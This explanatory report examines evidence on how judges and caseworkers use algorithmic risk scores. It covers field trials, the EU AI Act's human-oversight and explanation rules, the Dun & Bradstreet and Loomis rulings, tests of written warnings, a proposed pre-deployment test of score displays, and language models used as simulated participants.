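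Some professionals see uses for such tools. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), Portela and colleagues tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, an instrument that prison staff use in Catalonia. They asked online crowdworkers and a group of students and practitioners in relevant fields, including people who worked with RisCanvi, to predict whether people leaving prison would return within two years. Predictions tended to become more accurate with the tool's help, and the students and practitioners did better than the crowdworkers. In discussions afterwards, professionals rejected full automation but thought the tool could be useful for training and for double-checking difficult cases. The experiment used written cases, so it can't establish whether the same staff would use the tool that way at work.

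### When a judge's habits respond to the experiment

The trials share a weakness because they gave the same people some cases with the score and some without. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in any other. Raji and Liu argue that this assumption is doubtful when a single judge decides every case. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may pay little attention to a score that appears in only half of the files and rely on it more once it appears in all of them.

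In their simplest model, the chance that a judge follows the tool in a disagreement grows with the share of cases that come with a score:

chance of following = b + a × share of cases with a score

Suppose b is 0.1 and a is 0.3, and a judge who always followed the tool would impose cash bail 10 percentage points more often. In a trial that shows the score in half of the cases, the judge follows the tool in 25% of disagreements, so the measured increase is 2.5 points. If the court adopted the tool in every case, the judge would follow it in 40% of disagreements and the increase would be 4 points, so even a perfectly run trial would have missed over a third of the effect.

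Other habits would also distort the result. A judge who can handle only so many high-risk warnings may follow fewer of them as they become more frequent, in which case a trial that shows half of the scores would overstate the effect of showing all of them. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may stop trusting it. A judge who learns from the scores that defendants with old convictions are less risky than expected may apply that lesson to cases without a score, which would make cases with and without scores look more alike.

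The Dane County trial included a check for whether the order of the cases affected decisions, and it found no significant effect. Raji and Liu point out that this check cannot detect the problem they describe. In their model, the judge's habits depend on the overall share of cases that come with a score, which remains one half when the order is shuffled.

A simulation based on the Dane County data examined what would happen if several judges saw the score at different rates. For some groups of defendants, the measured effect changed as much as tenfold. This shows that the problem could be large, but not that it occurred, because the simulated judges' behavior was built into the model. Nobody has measured how a real judge's reliance changes when scores become more common.

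Utah's trial kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, and Colorado's did the same for each household. This did not prevent the same judge or worker from getting used to working both with and without the score. Randomizing judges as well as cases would prevent this, because some judges would always see the score and others never would. It requires many judges, since two judges may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

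Grimon and Mills looked for such effects. Children without a score fared no worse on days when more of the other families had one. The benefit was also stable over the first three quarters of the trial, which suggests that workers were not gradually applying what they had learned to everyone. Both checks were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. The tool's value also came from changes in what teams discussed, and those habits could easily carry over from one family to the next, in which case the trial would have understated the benefit.

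### No trial has compared displays

None of these field studies randomly varied the way professionals saw a score:

| Study | What differed between the cases compared | Explanation on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Dane County | Whether the judge saw the PSA | Same for every case with the PSA |
| Imai and colleagues, Utah | Whether the judge saw the PSA | Same for every case with the PSA |
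| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Whether the team could see the score | None |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | Which judge decided | Not varied |

Utah's printout listed the nine answers behind the PSA and the events in the defendant's record that led to them, so its judges saw some of the reasons for each score. But the trial can't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of the score and the recommendation. Pennsylvania changed its display, but for every judge at once and along with other changes. Yacoby and colleagues showed sitting judges counterfactual explanations, but only on written cases.

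A trial comparing displays would have to be larger than the one in Dane County. Showing the PSA there changed the rate of agreement by 5.6 points, and adding an explanation would probably change it by less. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size, researchers would need about four times as many cases, or roughly 7,600, which is fewer than Utah's trial had. In a court that already works from electronic files, researchers could easily add or remove an explanation at random, but they would need still more cases to find out whether it led to better decisions.

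## What can rules on human oversight expect from explanations?

No trial in a working court or agency has tested whether an explanation improves decisions, but legislators and judges have already written rules that depend on people understanding a tool's output. Human oversight is the requirement that a person can understand, question and override that output. Some of the rules are for officials, who need to know whether to follow the tool, and others are for the people affected by their decisions, who need to know how to challenge it.

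### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including credit scoring, assessing whether someone will reoffend, and helping courts apply the law to the facts of a case. It's debatable whether a fixed points table like the Public Safety Assessment's would count as an AI system, but a machine-learning version of Catalonia's RisCanvi probably would.

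Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

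Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of some decisions based on an Annex III system. The decision must have had legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies even when a human made the decision.

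It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14 but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Act's general application date has not changed, so Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in Section 1, so an agency could argue that the right has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027.

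Article 86 also requires an explanation of how much the score influenced officials, which they may not know themselves. Recording a provisional decision first would help. If Martin Cole's judge wrote down Level 2 before seeing the PSA's recommendation and ordered Level 3 afterwards, the court could tell Cole what the tool had changed.

### Explaining a score to the person it describes

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered counterfactual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator had relied on an automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company that produced the assessment told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

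An expert in the Austrian proceedings recommended giving the woman who was scored the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the judgment permits but doesn't require.

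The Court based this right on the customer's need to express her view and contest the decision. Cole could use a counterfactual in the same way. If he learns that he would have been at Level 2 without the pending charge, his lawyer knows that the charge is worth disputing. The counterfactual is less useful to the judge, and the sitting judges who tested such explanations misread them at first and then set them aside. The Court's judgment is therefore not evidence that counterfactuals improve an official's decisions.

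Counterfactuals don't show everything a person needs to check either. The Court treats access to the underlying data as a separate right, and Cole's case shows why. If a clerk wrongly recorded a felony conviction, Cole's new-arrest score would still be 5, so the conviction wouldn't appear in any counterfactual. He would find the mistake only in the full list of answers.

A company can't refuse all explanation by claiming that its formula is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see, according to the ruling summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

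The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it, so a person's rights may depend on how heavily someone else relies on a score. Criminal courts mostly fall under a different EU data protection law, so the ruling matters more directly for lenders and welfare agencies than for bail hearings.

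### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

American courts have tried to guide how judges use the score. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

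Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in the report and dispute the result. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in judging whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

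Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning with five cautions:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
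- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The tool was meant for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give the score. But all five concern COMPAS in general, and none gives an error rate or helps a judge recognise which defendants' scores are likely to be wrong. At best, they could correct a general tendency to follow the tool too often.

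The limits are also hard to enforce. The opinion lets judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, although a judge who does this is using the score to help decide who goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. An appeals court would struggle to tell these apart, because a judge can say afterwards, as the judge who sentenced Loomis did, that the sentence would have been the same without the score. No one can check that claim unless the judge recorded a decision before seeing the score.

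### Testing the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. As in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people could revise an estimate without changing their yes-or-no answer.

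Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested several possible reasons why the warnings had no effect. Simplifying the language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. The warnings also didn't change bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start, so the result doesn't depend on people defending an earlier answer. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes didn't change the result either.

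Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small effect, which became clearly significant only when the researchers added strong graphical warnings. Participants then followed the machine's advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth, so the more forceful warnings made their reliance worse.

The participants were laypeople deciding on bail, whereas the Wisconsin warnings are for sentencing judges, who may take an instruction from their own supreme court more seriously. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the part of Article 14 about staying aware of over-reliance. Staying aware of it is much like reading a warning about it, and doesn't tell anyone which outputs to reject.

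### Does oversight fix a bad tool or excuse it?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, objects more broadly to requiring human oversight. Governments often allow a controversial tool on the condition that a person oversees it, but the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. The condition therefore makes the tool seem safe without correcting its faults. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line official instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it.

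*Loomis* fits this argument well. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, after refusing a brief from the company. The majority still approved the tool's use, trusting judges to apply their discretion and the warnings. In the court's defence, the warnings disclosed the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, and the court required regular updates to them as new evidence appears.

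Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually concentrates on the official, and argues that it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Cole's lawyer, for example, may be better placed than the judge to find a false entry in Cole's record, and has a stronger motive to look for one.

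The best reply to Green is that officials have information the tool lacks. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted the state corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool couldn't take into account. The department encouraged staff to override the score in those cases.

Whether such overrides help depends on which cases officials choose. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and 65 are right. An official who overrides ten of them ends up with this many right answers:

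right answers = 65 + wrong predictions overridden − right predictions overridden

Suppose a tool gets 65 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right and an official overrides ten of them. If all ten were wrong, the number of correct predictions rises to 75. If the official picks the ten at random, about 3.5 will be wrong and 6.5 right, so the number falls to 62. Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of the overridden predictions were wrong, and only 35% of all the predictions are. Officials therefore need information that helps them identify cases where the tool is unusually unreliable. On a similar test, most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did no better than the algorithm, but about one in ten did.

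Green's objection and the reply apply to different kinds of error. A judge can learn at a hearing that Cole has just found a job and somewhere to live. But it takes hundreds of cases to see that the county's scores overstate the risk of arrest by ten percentage points. The need for discretion is a good reason to let judges override a score, but it doesn't justify installing one that nobody has checked. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

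### A test before deployment

An agency can collect part of this evidence by testing a display on the people who will use it. The test needs a comparison group that sees only the score and recommendation, because a comparison with unaided people would not separate the explanation's effect from the score's. Participants should be working judges or caseworkers with their usual files and the usual few minutes per case.

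The test also needs known errors. Past outcomes are a poor source of these, since a sound 45% estimate will look wrong for many defendants. A court could instead plant mistakes in the record. In one version of Cole's file, a prosecutor's letter would show that the earlier charge has been dropped, while the PSA would still count it as pending. The tool would recommend Level 3, but correct answers to its nine questions would lead to Level 2. Other participants would get the same file without the letter, so Level 3 would be the right recommendation under the county's matrix.

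Four of the abilities listed in Article 14 then become measurable:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the test would count |
|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | Planted mistakes that users report |
| Avoid over-reliance | Wrong recommendations that users follow |
| Interpret the output correctly | Users who can explain in their own words what the display means |
| Override the tool when appropriate | Wrong recommendations rejected, compared with right ones rejected |

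Asking users to explain the display would reveal the misreading that Yacoby and colleagues found. Some judges will depart from a correct recommendation because they disagree with the county's policy, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

Researchers have to report the rejection of right and wrong recommendations separately, because a test usually contains far more errors than daily work does. The effect in practice depends on e, the share of recommendations that are wrong in real use:

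change in right decisions = e × extra wrong recommendations rejected − (1 − e) × extra right recommendations rejected

Here are some invented results:

| | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30% | 50% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10% | 14% |
| Right decisions if half of recommendations are wrong | 60% | 68% |
| Right decisions if 5% of recommendations are wrong | 87% | 84% |

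The explanation looks very successful in a test where half of the recommendations are wrong, but it would lead to more bad decisions than the plain score in an office where only 5% are wrong. The two displays would lead to the same number of bad decisions if about one recommendation in six were wrong. A county could estimate its own rate of wrong recommendations by checking a random sample of past files. If it considers mistakes in one direction worse than mistakes in the other, it could weight the two parts of the formula accordingly.

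Small tests tend to detect the benefit and miss the harm. Suppose each user judges five faulty files and 15 sound ones, and the correlation between one user's decisions is 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a rise from 30% to 50%, would require about 26 users per display. The same chance of detecting the harm, a rise from 10% to 14%, would require about 165 users per display. With 26, the 95% confidence interval for that four-point harm would run from about −3 to +11 points. An agency shouldn't treat a non-significant result as proof that a display is harmless. It should decide in advance how much harm it would accept and require the whole interval to stay below that limit.

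The agency should also report both rates by race and other relevant groups, using pairs of files that differ only in that characteristic. Asking whether a display seems fair isn't enough, because participants in the study by Goyal and colleagues noticed gender bias more often with an explanation, yet their decisions were less even. Few agencies have enough staff to detect small racial differences in a test, so most would have to keep measuring after deployment. If an explanation fails the test, the agency can still use the plain score, provided the score has passed a check on local data.

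### Language models as stand-ins for judges

Recruiting 165 judges for each display would be impractical in most places, so language models are an appealing substitute. *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the 2026 paper that gave simulated participants a census record and comparable cases, tested 14 models on adaptations of five human experiments. It examined only whether a model ranks different explanations in the same order as people do, and doesn't claim that the model's scores will match theirs.

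The model can rank the displays correctly even if every score it predicts is wrong, as long as its errors are similar for each display. If it overstates everyone's accuracy by ten points, the ranking doesn't change. But suppose people score 66% with one display and 64% with another, and the model overstates the first by one point and the second by four. The simulated scores are then 67% and 68%, so the worse display ranks higher. Differences between explanations in human experiments are often this small, so slight differences in the model's errors could reverse the ranking.

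To study reliance, the researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' income task under three conditions: no AI advice, advice with feature attributions, and advice with comparable cases. They measured agreement using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. All 14 models had a positive correlation, and eight had 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero.

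This is less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and three of those correlate positively with the human order. Four models reproduced the order exactly. Nine had a correlation of 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring conditions and may have put the wrong one first. The human order is also uncertain, because the improvement Chen and colleagues found with comparable cases on this task fell just short of significance.

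The experiment also didn't compare predictions that had explanations with predictions alone, the comparison a court most needs, because its control group had no AI advice. The researchers recommend including a control without an explanation in future tests. They measured reliance by overall accuracy, which doesn't separate rejecting wrong advice from rejecting right advice. Even a correct ranking of the displays from such a test could mislead an agency, because which display is better may depend on how often the tool is wrong.

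The paper suggests about 100 simulated responses as a practical starting point, because samples of that size recovered 93.4% of the pairwise orderings in the full data. However, that figure measures agreement with the same model's larger sample, not with people, so collecting more responses makes the result more stable but no closer to how people respond.

More capable models aren't necessarily better stand-ins for people. When the researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' biography task with language models, the models were already so accurate without help that advice could improve their answers only slightly, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. A model that always spots the dropped charge in Cole's file would be a poor guide to whether a tired judge will notice it.

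The researchers present their method as a complement to user testing, and a court could reasonably use it to find confusing wording or narrow ten possible displays to two. Nobody has tested whether simulated judges would mistake a counterfactual for a new fact about the defendant, as real judges did in Yacoby and colleagues' study. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the models the same screens and wording, although a model trained on the study might repeat its findings.
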